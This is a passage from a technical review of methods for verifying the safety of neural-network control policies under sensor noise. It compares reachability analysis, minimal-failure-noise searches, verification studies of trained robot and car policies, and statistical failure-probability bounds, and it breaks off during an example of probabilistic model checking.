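Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, developed a way to find an invariant set when every observation is noisy. For a stable machine with a linear model, it works as follows:

1. Assume a limit on the size of the observations.
2. Use a network verifier to find the largest action for any observation within that limit.
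3. Calculate the largest observation that such actions and the noise could ever produce.
4. If this is within the assumed limit, the proof is complete. Otherwise, raise the limit and try again, until the possible states exceed what is safe.

The argument avoids circularity by considering the first observation to exceed its limit. An earlier action would have to exceed its own limit to cause this, but that action would require an even earlier observation above the limit, which is a contradiction. Lyapunov and barrier functions can also establish invariant sets, using a formula instead of a separate limit for each variable.

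Verifying an unstable machine takes one more step. A pole balanced on a cart, for example, falls over unless the controller keeps moving the cart, so the physics alone gives no useful bounds on the motion. Wang and colleagues therefore first combine the physics with a linear approximation of the policy. The verifier then only has to bound the difference between the policy and that approximation separately. This uses the same cancellation that removed the false alarm at the wall.

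The method was tested on a network that balances a pole using noisy measurements of its angle. A traditional method, which uses only the network's steepest response, could prove safety for measurement errors up to 0.014 degrees. The new method could prove it for errors 5.3 times as large when the pole was allowed to deviate by up to 0.7 degrees.

They also looked for the worst sequence of errors. They calculated how an error at each earlier step would affect the pole's angle at a chosen moment, then gave every error its maximum size and the sign that would increase the deviation. This calculation ignored the nonlinear part of the policy, so the result may not be the true worst case.

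The designed sequence of errors was still far worse than random noise. With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, the largest deviation in a million random steps was also about 0.07 degrees. The designed sequence produced a deviation of 0.44 degrees, about six times as much, in 2,500 steps. Its errors pushed in time with the system's natural swing, and random errors almost never keep up that rhythm for long.

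These tests used a linear model of the cart and pole, so the proofs apply to the model and not directly to the full simulation. Wang and colleagues also tried learning a model from simulated runs and adding a bound on its error. They estimated the bound by repeatedly resampling the data, so it is likely to hold but not certain.

Wang and colleagues note that, even without noise, many trained policies that earned a perfect reward in the standard training environment eventually became unstable in longer simulations. The team had to change the reward to obtain a policy stable enough to analyse.

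### Working backwards from a collision

Forward reachability begins with the machine's possible initial states. Everett and colleagues point out that one can also work backward from a given set of states to find those from which the machine could reach it. For safety, that set contains the collisions, and every state that could lead to one is unsafe.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability answers this question by giving every state a value, the smallest margin that the worst possible errors could force in the time remaining. For the robot, the margin is its distance minus 0.4. With no steps left, V₀(x) = x − 0.4. With k steps left,

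V_k(x) = min { x − 0.4, min over |e| ≤ ε of V_{k−1}(x − π(x + e)) }

where π is the policy. The first term is the margin now, and the second is the worst margin later. If the value is negative, some sequence of errors causes a collision.

With ε = 0.2 and one step left, the value is negative for every distance below 0.5 metres. With two, three, four and five steps left, this limit rises to 0.7, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.9 metres. A robot at 2 metres is therefore safe for four steps but not for five, as in the first table. With ε = 0.1 or less, the limit stays at 0.4 metres however many steps are left.

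The usual version of this method also searches for the best controller and assumes access to the true state. Lin and colleagues avoid that assumption by keeping the policy fixed, so that only the observation error and any outside disturbance can vary. They assume that both always take their most harmful values. This tests whether a finished policy is safe. They leave the harder problem of finding the best policy for noisy observations to later work.

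Real machines move continuously, so the formula above becomes a differential equation:

min { ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d)

Here l is the current margin, f gives the direction and speed of motion, and d is the disturbance. H is the fastest rate at which the opponent can reduce the value. A computer solves the equation on a grid of states, working backwards from the final moment, when V equals l.

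Finding H exactly requires searching all possible errors at each grid point. That is easy for a simple steering formula, such as the one in the taxiing study, but hard for a neural network. Lin and colleagues therefore use a network verifier to find the lowest and highest command at every grid point, and let the opponent choose any command in between. This is another over-approximation, because no real error may be able to produce some of those commands.

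The value at each grid point summarises all the ways the system could fail from there, so the computer never has to enclose a spreading set of states in a simple shape, which avoids the wrapping effect. However, the solution between grid points is approximate, and the number of points multiplies with every additional variable.

### The rover in the dark

Lin and colleagues tested the method on the simulated rover mentioned earlier, which is based on a NASA concept for long trips across the Moon at night. The rover drives around obstacles at 1 metre per second. For every second its headlights are off, its position error can grow by 10 centimetres and its heading error by 0.02 radians. Switching on the lights resets both errors to zero but uses a lot of energy.

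The two controllers were a planner that stored its commands on a grid and a neural network trained to imitate it. For the planner, the computer could find the worst error by searching the stored commands. For the network, α,β-CROWN computed limits on the turning rate at 100 million combinations of position, heading and time. This took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, while solving the equation took 20 seconds.

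The network's unsafe region was always larger than the planner's. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network's imperfect copying of the planner and to inexact output bounds from α,β-CROWN, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The rover has only one command, the turning rate, and a network's output changes continuously with its input, so the network can output every rate between its true minimum and maximum. Any looseness in the computed range of commands must therefore come from the verifier's bounds.

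Lin and colleagues also tested the planner, not the network, with random simulation. For every state on the grid, they ran 10,000 simulations with random errors and recorded the smallest margin. The estimates stopped changing noticeably within the first tenth of the runs, but they still missed many unsafe states. For some of these, Lin and colleagues show a specific sequence of errors that leads to a collision, which confirms that those states are not false alarms.

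The same calculation can determine when the rover needs its lights. Lin and colleagues first found the states that are unsafe even with perfect observations. For every other state, they calculated how long the rover could drive in the dark before the growing errors might bring it into one of those unsafe states. The rover switches on its lights just before this time runs out. With the network, it switches them on slightly earlier than with the planner, but it can still drive in the dark for long periods.

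A separate test compared the method with NNV 2.0, a verification tool that encloses the possible states in geometric shapes. Both methods analysed the same network, with one round obstacle and a fixed error bound of 0.5 metres and 0.1 radians. The table shows the size of each method's calculated unsafe region, in square metres times radians. The last column excludes the obstacle itself, which is unsafe by definition and has a size of about 19.7.

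| Time covered | Hamilton-Jacobi | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 3.6 |

NNV's unsafe region was between 1.9 and 3.2 times as large. Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect, but the ratio hardly changes without the obstacle. The table therefore shows clearly that NNV was less precise in this test, but it is weaker evidence that NNV's relative error grew over time.

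The comparison used a setting in which NNV puts a new box around the states at every step. A more precise setting reduced the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04, but the number of shapes grew too quickly for longer periods to be practical. The Hamilton-Jacobi method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 15 minutes for NNV on 24 processor cores. Its advantage may not hold for machines with many more variables, because the method's grid would be too large.

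### The smallest noise that causes a failure

All these methods start with a noise bound and check whether the policy is safe under that bound. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the smallest bound at which the policy can fail. The method works for policies that choose from a few fixed actions.

Suppose a cruder robot can either stop or move 0.5 metres, and it moves whenever its reading is 1.2 metres or more. Without noise, it drives from 2 metres from the wall to 1.5, then to 1.0, and stops. An error of 0.2 metres would make it move on to 0.5. It would then take an error of at least 0.7 metres to make it hit the wall.

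The method builds a tree of such possibilities, in which every branch is an action:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. For every action, find the smallest error that would make the policy choose it. The policy's normal action needs no error.
3. Give each new state the largest error needed anywhere on the path to it.
4. Continue from the unexplored state with the smallest such number.
5. Stop when that state is a collision. Its number is the smallest noise that can cause one.

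For step 2, Krish and colleagues run a network verifier called nnenum with different noise bounds. They repeatedly halve the interval that contains the necessary error until they know it to within 0.01% of the sensor's range.

For the crude robot, the search first follows the run without noise, then tries the paths that need an error of 0.2. The next smallest error is just over 0.3, which makes the robot stop too early, at 1.5 metres. None of these paths leads to a collision with an error below 0.7, so the search eventually reaches the collision that needs 0.7.

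An engineer can stop the search early and still have a useful guarantee. If the search has explored every path that needs noise of up to 0.2 without finding a collision, and the next path needs 0.3, then any collision needs noise of at least 0.3. The guarantee covers only runs up to the maximum length the engineer has set.

The search can also run backwards from a collision to a state that would normally be safe. Krish and colleagues did this for a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Errors of 0.63% of each sensor's range were enough to lead the aircraft into a collision. If only the angle to the other aircraft was wrong, the error had to be 1.4% of the range, or about 5 degrees.

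For formation flight, in which one aircraft has to join another, the smallest noise in 16 runs was 7.1%, equivalent to a position error of just under 100 feet. For CartPole, the standard pole-balancing problem, the paper reports 1.6% in the case it uses to compare its method with others. It also claims that less than 1% was enough in all its test systems, which is inconsistent with the 7.1% for formation flight.

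In the CartPole comparison, three existing attack methods searched for failures without a guarantee of finding them. One, which trains a second network to choose the errors, first succeeded at 1.65% noise, almost the true minimum. The other two first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. An engineer relying on either of these two would have thought the policy could tolerate about eight times as much noise as it could.

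Every failure that Krish and colleagues found needed noise at more than one step. Most failures needed it at more than three quarters of the steps in the collision-avoidance system and formation flight, and at fewer than half in CartPole and a Moon-landing task. This is strong evidence for checking whole runs, since small errors caused these failures only in combination. However, Krish and colleagues searched for the smallest errors, so a single larger error might also cause a failure.

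The guarantee for each run also depends on where it starts. The crude robot needs an error of 0.7 to hit the wall from 2 metres, but from 2.39 metres it stops at 0.89, and an error of 0.31 is enough. Krish and colleagues chose the starting or collision states by sampling. For the collision-avoidance system, they also tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose where to search next. It needed about 110 searches to get close to the smallest noise level known to cause a failure, compared with more than 200 for random sampling, but it often settled on 0.65% and missed the failure at 0.63%. An untested state might fail with even less noise.

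The runs were also short, lasting at most 15 steps in CartPole, or 0.3 seconds at the usual 0.02 seconds per step. The errors that Wang and colleagues designed for their pole built up over 50 seconds, so a 15-step search could not find that kind of failure.

Longer runs are difficult to check because the tree can grow exponentially. In formation flight, the policy had four rudder settings and four throttle settings, so every state had up to 16 successors. Ten steps could produce about a trillion paths, although the search only explores those that need the least noise. More settings would make the policy more realistic but the tree larger. Krish and colleagues took the errors that caused collisions with these limited settings and applied them to the original policy, which can choose any rudder and throttle position. The aircraft came close to each other but did not collide in any run.

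## What have studies found when they verified policies after training?

Pass rates for trained policies range from nearly 100% to nearly zero. A study by He and colleagues found that 94% to 99% of the states checked passed a test with small sensor errors. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) found that 96% of the policies tested could drive into an obstacle that the sensors had detected. Both groups trained small networks to steer the same model of robot, a TurtleBot3. Most of the difference comes from the tests, because the first group allowed tiny errors around states from recorded runs, whereas the second allowed almost any reading with an obstacle close ahead.

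### The VIA experiment

He et al. at the University of Liverpool developed VIA, a training method that limits CVaR (the average cost of the worst episodes), and compared it with six other methods. In simulation, a robot crossed a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, four of them placed randomly. Each run ended when the robot reached the goal or collided, or after 300 steps.

VIA gives the policy an extra input, the cost budget that remains in the episode. The budget starts at u, an estimate of the cost at which the worst 10% of episodes begins. After each round of 70 episodes, VIA corrects this estimate:

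u ← u + β(P − 0.1)

Here P is the share of episodes with a cost of at least u, and β is a small step size. If 14 of the 70 episodes have a cost of at least u, P is 0.2 and u rises. A critic predicts a range of possible future costs, and the policy is penalized for the average of the predicted costs that exceed its remaining budget.

Two of the other methods, TD3 and TD7, have no safety constraint. SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit average cost, while WCSAC and CVaR-CPO limit CVaR. He et al. rebuilt all of them on TD3, so they differed mainly in how they handled cost. Every policy had 26 hidden units, which kept the networks small enough for POLAR to verify.

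After training, He and colleagues applied the one-step check described earlier to every recorded state, using POLAR's limits for ε = 0.01 and nine simulated commands per state. The safety rate is the share of evaluated states that pass. The table gives averages over five training runs per method, and all values except cost are percentages.

| Method | Limit in training | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate, successful runs | Safety rate, collision runs | Safety rate, all runs |
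|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 76.7 | 15.0 | – | 98.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| TD7 | None | 78.0 | 12.0 | – | 97.3 | 84.7 | 95.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 64.0 | 36.0 | 3.52 | 97.4 | 86.4 | 94.3 |
| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0 | 4.0 | 1.17 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 97.4 |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0 | 12.0 | 1.79 | 97.5 | 88.1 | 95.6 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0 | 24.0 | 3.22 | 96.5 | 87.2 | 94.1 |
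| VIA | CVaR | 98.3 | 1.7 | 1.52 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.1 |

The verification proves only the limits on the two commands. The rest is a sampled test of one control interval, which He and colleagues call "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety", and the noise bound ε did not come from a sensor. A safety rate of 99.1% therefore doesn't show how often whole runs are safe, or how often the robot would be safe with a real laser scanner.

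The extra input causes another problem because the check uses the starting budget at every state, whereas the budget changes during an episode. At each step, VIA subtracts the cost from the remaining budget and divides the result by 0.99, so a positive budget grows to about 2.5 times its starting value after 90 steps without cost. The check may therefore analyse the policy's response to an input that the policy would not have received at that point in the run.

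### Average cost, collisions and the safety rate

He and colleagues conclude from the table that average cost is not enough to judge safety. RCPO had the lowest average cost, 1.17 compared with 1.52 for VIA, but its safety rate was 97.4%, lower than VIA's 99.1%.

The difference in safety rate is fairly convincing because the rate varied little between training runs (standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6 points). The 0.35 difference in cost is not convincing, because both methods' costs had standard deviations of about 1.5, so another five training runs could easily put VIA ahead. The two measures also rank the five constrained methods in nearly the same order, with only RCPO and VIA swapped at the top and CVaR-CPO and SAC-Lagrangian swapped at the bottom.

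TD3 had the second-highest overall safety rate, 98.4%, even though it had no safety constraint and collided in 15% of its runs. RCPO collided in 4% of its runs but had a lower overall safety rate.

One possible reason is that the safety rate counts states, not runs. A collision ends a run early, so it may add few states, while a robot that circles in open space until time runs out adds 300. About 8% of TD3's runs ended in neither success nor collision. Suppose 100 runs consist of 77 successes with 90 states each, 15 collisions with 30 states each and 8 timeouts with 300 states each. If every state in the timeouts passes and the states in the other runs pass at TD3's reported rates, the overall safety rate is 98.5%, almost exactly the reported figure.

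Every method had a lower safety rate in its collision runs, so the check does reflect danger. But 94.4% of the states in VIA's collision runs still passed. At that rate, a run of 90 states could end in a collision with only five failed checks. Similarly, for the robot at the wall with ε = 0.2, if every reading is 0.2 metres too long, four of the five states before the collision pass, a safety rate of 80%. Without noise, every state passes and the same policy scores 100%.

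He and colleagues do not report the share of runs in which every state passes, which would be more informative than the safety rate. A safety rate of 99.1% means an average of 0.8 failed states in a run of 90 states. If the failures were spread at random, only about 44% of runs would have none, but the share could be far higher if the failures were concentrated in a few runs.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. VIA leads TD3 by 0.7 points, and both rates varied by about that much between training runs. The collision rates appear to come from 50 or 60 runs per method, in which case VIA's 1.7% is a single collision and RCPO's 4.0% is two.

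### Was it the limit on CVaR?

He and colleagues present larger safety margins as a general benefit of CVaR constraints, but their table supports this only for VIA. The other two CVaR methods had safety rates of 95.6% and 94.1%, below both RCPO and plain TD3. Without VIA, the average safety rate is about 95% for the CVaR methods, 96% for the methods that limit average cost and 97% for the unconstrained ones. With only two methods in each group, these averages don't show that constraints do harm, but if limiting CVaR made policies easier to verify, we would expect the CVaR methods to have the highest average.

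They also trained VIA with different definitions of the worst episodes:

| Episodes that count towards CVaR | Success | Collisions | Safety rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% (α = 0.1) | 86.0% | 12.0% | 98.7% |
| Worst 50% (α = 0.5) | 90.0% | 10.0% | 97.6% |
| Worst 10% (α = 0.9) | 98.3% | 1.7% | 99.1% |

Even when VIA used the average over the worst 90% of episodes, which is close to an ordinary average, it had a higher safety rate than all six other methods. Concentrating on the worst 10% greatly reduced collisions but added only 0.4 points to the safety rate, and the intermediate setting had the lowest safety rate of the three settings. He et al. write that the safety metrics improved consistently as α rose, which is true of the collision rate but not of the overall safety rate.

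So most of VIA's high safety rate probably comes from something other than its focus on rare disasters, perhaps from the way it estimates u and sets the penalty from recent episodes. The comparison may also have disadvantaged the other methods. SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC were designed for a different base algorithm, and RCPO and CVaR-CPO for training on fresh data only. He et al. moved all four to TD3 but kept the recommended method-specific settings from the original papers.

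### Collisions on the physical robot

The simulation results carried over only partly to a physical robot, a four-wheeled Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory with the same layout. In 500 runs, VIA's success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0% and its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%. The safety rate was 99.2%, almost the same as in simulation.

He and colleagues take the stable safety rate as a sign that the policy keeps its verified margins under real-world disturbances. The same results can be read less favourably, because collisions became almost five times as frequent and the safety rate did not reflect the increase.

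He et al. attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and to delays between a command and the robot's response. The check doesn't cover sensor errors above 0.01, and its simulation assumes ideal motion. An error that pushes the robot the same way for several steps can also cause a collision that no check of a single interval would predict. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. A first step would be to measure how often sensor errors exceeded 0.01 in the collision runs.

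The average computed range of turning-rate commands grew from 0.087 radians per second in simulation to 0.099 in the laboratory, while the range of speed commands stayed at about 0.02 metres per second. The network was therefore about as sensitive to small input errors in the laboratory as in simulation. This result applies only to the states the network visited, and collisions also depend on what happens after each command.

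### Every reading near an obstacle

Amir and colleagues described a dangerous situation directly, so they did not need recorded states or a noise bound. Their TurtleBot3 had seven laser beams and could move 5 centimetres forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. In the dangerous situation, an obstacle is less than 18.5 centimetres away in one of the three central beams, the other beams show enough room to turn, and the goal can be in any direction. The policy fails if any combination of readings that fits this description makes it choose "forward".

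They trained 780 policies with three standard algorithms and no cost budget, although collisions reduced the reward. Each policy had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes. The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies failed.

| Algorithm | Obstacle ahead | Ahead and to the left | Ahead and to the right | At least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 248 | 259 | 258 | 260 |
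| Reinforce | 254 | 255 | 252 | 256 |
| PPO | 197 | 196 | 207 | 236 |

In total, 752 of the 780 policies failed at least one collision test. They could still have high success in training because the tests cover combinations of readings that the robot may almost never meet. For each failure, the verifier Marabou returned specific readings that make the network choose "forward", so the failures aren't false alarms caused by over-approximation. Tests on a physical robot also confirmed that policies that had failed verification behaved badly.

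The true number of failures may be even higher, because the researchers counted a violation only if "forward" scored higher than both turns by a set margin. They chose a margin larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores in ordinary runs. A policy that passed could therefore still choose "forward" by a narrower margin and hit the obstacle.

A search for bad readings that follows the network's gradients, a common way to attack neural networks, found 1,421 violations. The verifier Marabou found 2,126 with the same margin, so the gradient search missed a third of them.

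Amir and colleagues also looked for endless loops, in which the robot turns on the spot forever. These checks cover several decisions without a map of the surroundings, because the beams are 30 degrees apart and each turn is also 30 degrees. After a turn, six of the seven readings move to the neighbouring beam and only one is new. The verifier can therefore link twelve decisions into a full circle. However, 9.6% of all queries reached the 12-hour time limit, and all of those were for full circles.

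Of the 780 policies, 619 could get stuck alternating between right and left turns. Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six tests. One moved towards an obstacle straight ahead only if the obstacle was at least 0.88 metres away, while the other did so at distances down to 0.42 metres. This difference matters because a robot that never moves passes every collision test, so engineers need to measure usefulness as well as safety.

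More training did not reliably help policies pass verification. The researchers saved five versions of each policy during training and checked whether a later version failed a full-circle test that an earlier one had passed. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A proof for one version of a network therefore does not apply to the next, even if both have the same success rate.

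### Proofs over many steps

Policies trained with a cost limit can also score high in tests but yield few safety proofs. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained policies with five constrained methods and checked whole runs from every starting state in a region. They assumed accurate observations, so these checks are easier than checks with noise at every step. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five methods. The tests used ten million sampled starting states.

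| Task | Steps | Starts safe in tests | Starting region proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 99.9% | 88.5% to 99.8% |
| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 87.8% to 94.2% | 72.0% to 82.6% |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 83.4% to 99.9% | 0% to 60.4% |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 99.1% to 99.6% | 0% to 57.1% |
| Drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 15 | 63.6% to 89.4% | 0% to 41.1% |

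For the drone among moving obstacles, no starting states could be proved safe for four of the five methods, although fewer than 1% led to a violation in tests. Most of these missing proofs must therefore be due to over-approximation. For the car, however, 6% to 12% of the starting states were actually unsafe.

"Failed verification" therefore means something different in each study. Amir and colleagues had a counterexample for every failure. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik only lacked a proof, and many of the policies they could not verify may be safe from most starting states. A failed state in the VIA study falls between these two cases, because one of the nine commands leads too close to an obstacle, but the network might never output that combination of speed and turning rate.

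The lane-following results also depend heavily on how the summary figure is defined. RESPO, a constrained method, was proved safe over 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region, but over at most 7 steps from the entire region. The 80-step result may be enough for an operator who can choose where the car starts, but any other operator needs the result for the entire region.

Looseness in the verifier does not fully explain the low shares. When the researchers included the verifier's bounds in the training objective, the same verifier proved the resulting policies safe from the entire starting region in all five tasks. Training with an ordinary cost limit does not favour policies that are easy to verify over equally safe ones that are hard to verify.

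### Certificates for policies that see images

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, included noise at every step. Their simulated car receives an image of the road. One network estimates the positions of other vehicles from the image, and a second uses those estimates to choose an action. The researchers call this partially supervised reinforcement learning, because the first network learns from the true positions, which a simulator can supply during training, while the second learns from rewards.

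The split makes it possible to state what "safe" means, because a collision is easy to define by the positions of the cars but very hard to define by pixels. It also divides the verification into two steps. The verifier first bounds the estimated positions for any change to the pixels up to ε, then finds every action that an estimate within those bounds could cause.

Their algorithm, TASC, looks for the largest noise bound it can certify from a fixed list:

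1. Simulate the normal run from a known starting state. If it is unsafe, stop.
2. Take the next noise bound on the list and find all actions the policy could choose at each state of the run.
3. For every new action, simulate what follows. If this leads to an unsafe state, return the previous noise bound.
4. Otherwise, repeat the check at the new states until none remain, then go back to step 2.

The crude robot from the last section hits the wall from 2 metres only if the error reaches 0.7. If TASC is given a list of errors to test, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it finds no collision up to 0.6 but finds one at 0.8, so it returns 0.6. This result is never too high if the limits on the actions are sound, and if they are also exact, it is too low by at most one step of the list.

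The tree of possible runs is very large, but at each state the noise can usually lead the policy to only a few different actions. In three driving scenarios, TASC explored less than 5% of the tree for five-step runs and less than 0.001% for fifteen-step runs. Each certificate covers one starting state and assumes that traffic behaves as it does in the simulation.

Ordinarily trained policies reliably earned high rewards, but TASC could not certify them against any meaningful amount of noise. Standard adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the image, did not help and often reduced the reward. Training on guaranteed limits for both the action scores and the estimated positions gave the most consistent results. This fits Liu, Guo and colleagues' earlier finding that a search can miss the worst perturbation.

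### Constrained against unconstrained policies

Only the VIA study applied the same check to policies trained with and without a cost constraint, and its results are mixed. Amir and colleagues used only unconstrained methods, while Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik used only constrained ones. *SMC-ES* (2026) reports no violations for its own verified policies when a simulated humanoid has to keep to a speed limit, compared with 18.95 for PPO-Lag and 23.23 for FOCOPS, which are both constrained methods. The PPO-Lag and FOCOPS policies earned 3% to 5% more reward. However, their results come from an earlier benchmark of ordinary performance, so they don't show how those policies would do under verification.

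The studies agree much more clearly that success in training poorly predicts verification results. This holds for robots and simulated cars, for policies with and without a cost limit, and for checks of one decision or many. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, likewise start with trained controllers that fail closed-loop verification in three control tasks, then repair them.

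The studies also found large differences between policies that looked equally good. Among Amir and colleagues' policies, all with at least 96% success, PPO produced 24 that passed the three collision tests and DDQN produced none. In the VIA study, two methods with the same kind of constraint differed by five points in safety rate. An engineer can train many candidates and keep those that pass, without knowing which training method is best. Amir and colleagues propose this, though with their methods it took 780 candidates to find two.

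The effect of the constraint is still unclear because none of these studies ran a fair test of it. Such a test would train the same network many times with a cost limit and many times without one, then compare how much measured sensor error each policy tolerates over a whole run.

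## When is a probability of failure more useful than a worst-case proof?

With ε = 0.2 metres, the robot at the wall fails a worst-case check over five steps, because five readings that are all far too long lead to a collision. The check gives no idea how often that would happen. To calculate a probability, we need to know how the errors are distributed. Suppose that they are independent and equally likely to take any value between −0.2 and 0.2 metres. From 2 metres, the distance after five steps is then

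x₅ = 0.547 − (e₄/2 + e₃/4 + e₂/8 + e₁/16 + e₀/32),

where e₀ is the first error. (The formula is wrong for runs in which the robot stops early, but none of those collide within five steps.) For a collision, the sum in brackets must exceed 0.147, and it can never exceed 0.194. Only 0.46% of error combinations are that bad, or one run in 216. An engineer who tries 100 test runs has a 63% chance of seeing no collision at all.

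A failure probability means little without the length of the run it applies to. The robot's probability of collision rises to about 34% by step ten and 91% by step twenty. Once the robot is within 0.45 metres of the wall, it can't back away, and each further step has at least a one-in-eight chance of ending in a collision, so it will almost surely collide eventually.

### Counting failures in simulated runs

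The formula for the wall works because the robot is so simple. For a larger policy, engineers can simulate many random runs, count the failures and add a margin for luck. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, do this with scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition that must hold with high probability by the same condition on N sampled runs. The method sets aside the k runs that violate the condition and limits the probability p that a new run will violate it:

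p ≤ (k + L + √(L² + 2kL)) / N, with L = ln(1/β)

Here 1 − β is the confidence. If many teams repeated the whole procedure with fresh runs, at most a fraction β of them would get a limit that is too low.

For the robot at the wall, 10,000 runs of five steps would produce about 46 collisions. At 99.999% confidence, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.92% on the collision rate, twice the true rate. With 1,000 runs and five collisions, the limit is 3.2%. The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of sensors, so a policy too large for any verifier needs no more runs than the two-neuron one.

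Very low failure rates, however, are hard to confirm by testing. The formula requires about six million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails. An exact calculation for the case of no failures halves this to about three million, which is still far more than anyone could do with a physical robot.

Singh and Easwaran tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with one policy trained briefly and one trained for longer. The table shows the probability of safe behaviour guaranteed with 99.999% confidence, based on 10,000 runs.

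| Task | Briefly trained | Trained for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation around an unsafe area | 33.3% | 99.7% |
| Mountain car | 30.3% | 82.4% |
| Cart-pole | 14.1% | 98.4% |

A run counts as safe here if its total cost is at most 20. Each step in the unsafe area costs 10 in the first two tasks and 5 in the third, so a run can spend two steps there in the first two tasks, or four in the third, and still count as safe. The method also learns a "barrier region" that is meant to contain the policy's runs, but this region overlapped the unsafe area in every task, even for the better policies, so it is not an invariant set that keeps the machine out of the unsafe area.

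An upper bound on the violation probability also doesn't show whether the policy is dangerous or the sample was just too small. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) therefore calculate a lower bound too, in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. A wide gap between the two bounds means engineers know little about the policy's safety.

All these limits assume that the sampled runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the runs in service. The policy must also be fixed before sampling starts. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes a method that, when a policy fails, adds the failed scenarios to the training set, retrains the policy, and restarts the statistical check from scratch. Keeping the old runs would mean testing the new policy partly on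 cases it had trained on.

### Sampling inside a verifier

Sampling can also make a one-step check less conservative. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling to narrow the neuron ranges on which linear bounds depend.

PT-LiRPA runs the network on random inputs from the noise range and records the lowest and highest value at each neuron. It then calculates linear bounds from these narrower ranges.

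A result by the statistician Samuel Wilks bounds the share of inputs that would push a neuron above the highest value in a random sample. If more than 1% of inputs would do so, the probability that a sample of 459 contains none of them is less than 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. So with 99% confidence, no more than 1% of inputs would push the neuron above the sampled maximum.

This doesn't limit how far those inputs exceed the bound, and a rare input could in principle give a far larger value. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli therefore use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, to limit the size of the error. Unlike earlier probabilistic methods, PT-LiRPA doesn't require the distribution of the sensor errors, because it draws its own samples.

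On image-recognition networks, PT-LiRPA certified noise bounds up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers could, with at least 99% confidence. It also gave answers for some competition problems where worst-case tools had been inconclusive. We can't tell from the ratio how much of the extra range is safe but hard to prove safe, and how much may contain rare violations that the samples missed.

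### How much of the noise range is unsafe?

Suppose the robot is 2.4 metres from the wall, ε is 0.2 metres and the speed limit is 0.98 metres per step. The robot breaks the limit whenever its reading is above 2.46 metres, and such readings make up 35% of the noise range. A worst-case check would return "unsafe" whether this share was 35% or 0.001%.

Calculating the unsafe share exactly is a #P-hard counting problem, even harder than ordinary verification, so most tools that map unsafe readings approximate it. RF-ProVe, introduced in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), builds randomised decision trees from sampled inputs. The trees divide the noise range into boxes, and the method draws new samples inside each box to check that it contains only unsafe inputs. Wilks's result then gives high-confidence bounds on how much of the boxes' volume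 is unsafe and how much of the unsafe region they cover.

In the comparison in Marzari and colleagues' survey, the maps from RF-ProVe, ε-ProVe and PREMAP left out between 9% and 25% of the unsafe region. A risk estimate based only on the mapped region would therefore be too low. For example, if the boxes in a map fill 6% of the noise range but contain only 75% of the unsafe readings, the true unsafe share is 8%.

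The share equals the probability of an unsafe action only if every error in the range is equally likely. If each error is instead the sum of two independent errors, each uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 metres, small errors are more common and the robot breaks its speed limit on 24.5% of readings instead of 35%. Even the correct probability applies only to one decision at one distance. Calculating the probability for a whole run also requires knowing how the robot moves and how the errors are related. The safety rate in the VIA study has a similar limitation because it is a share of recorded states.

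### Model checking with probabilities

Probabilistic model checking follows the possible runs of a system and adds up the probabilities of those that fail. It needs a finite number of states, but a robot's position is continuous. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) solves this by grouping nearby states into boxes. The paper models randomness in the motors rather than the sensors, giving each command a 20% chance of being carried out twice.

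The crude robot from an earlier section, which moves 0.5 metres whenever its reading is at least 1.2 metres, shows how the method works. Suppose its sensor is perfect but each move has a 20% chance of happening twice. The calculation starts with a box of positions from 2.0 to 2.4 metres.

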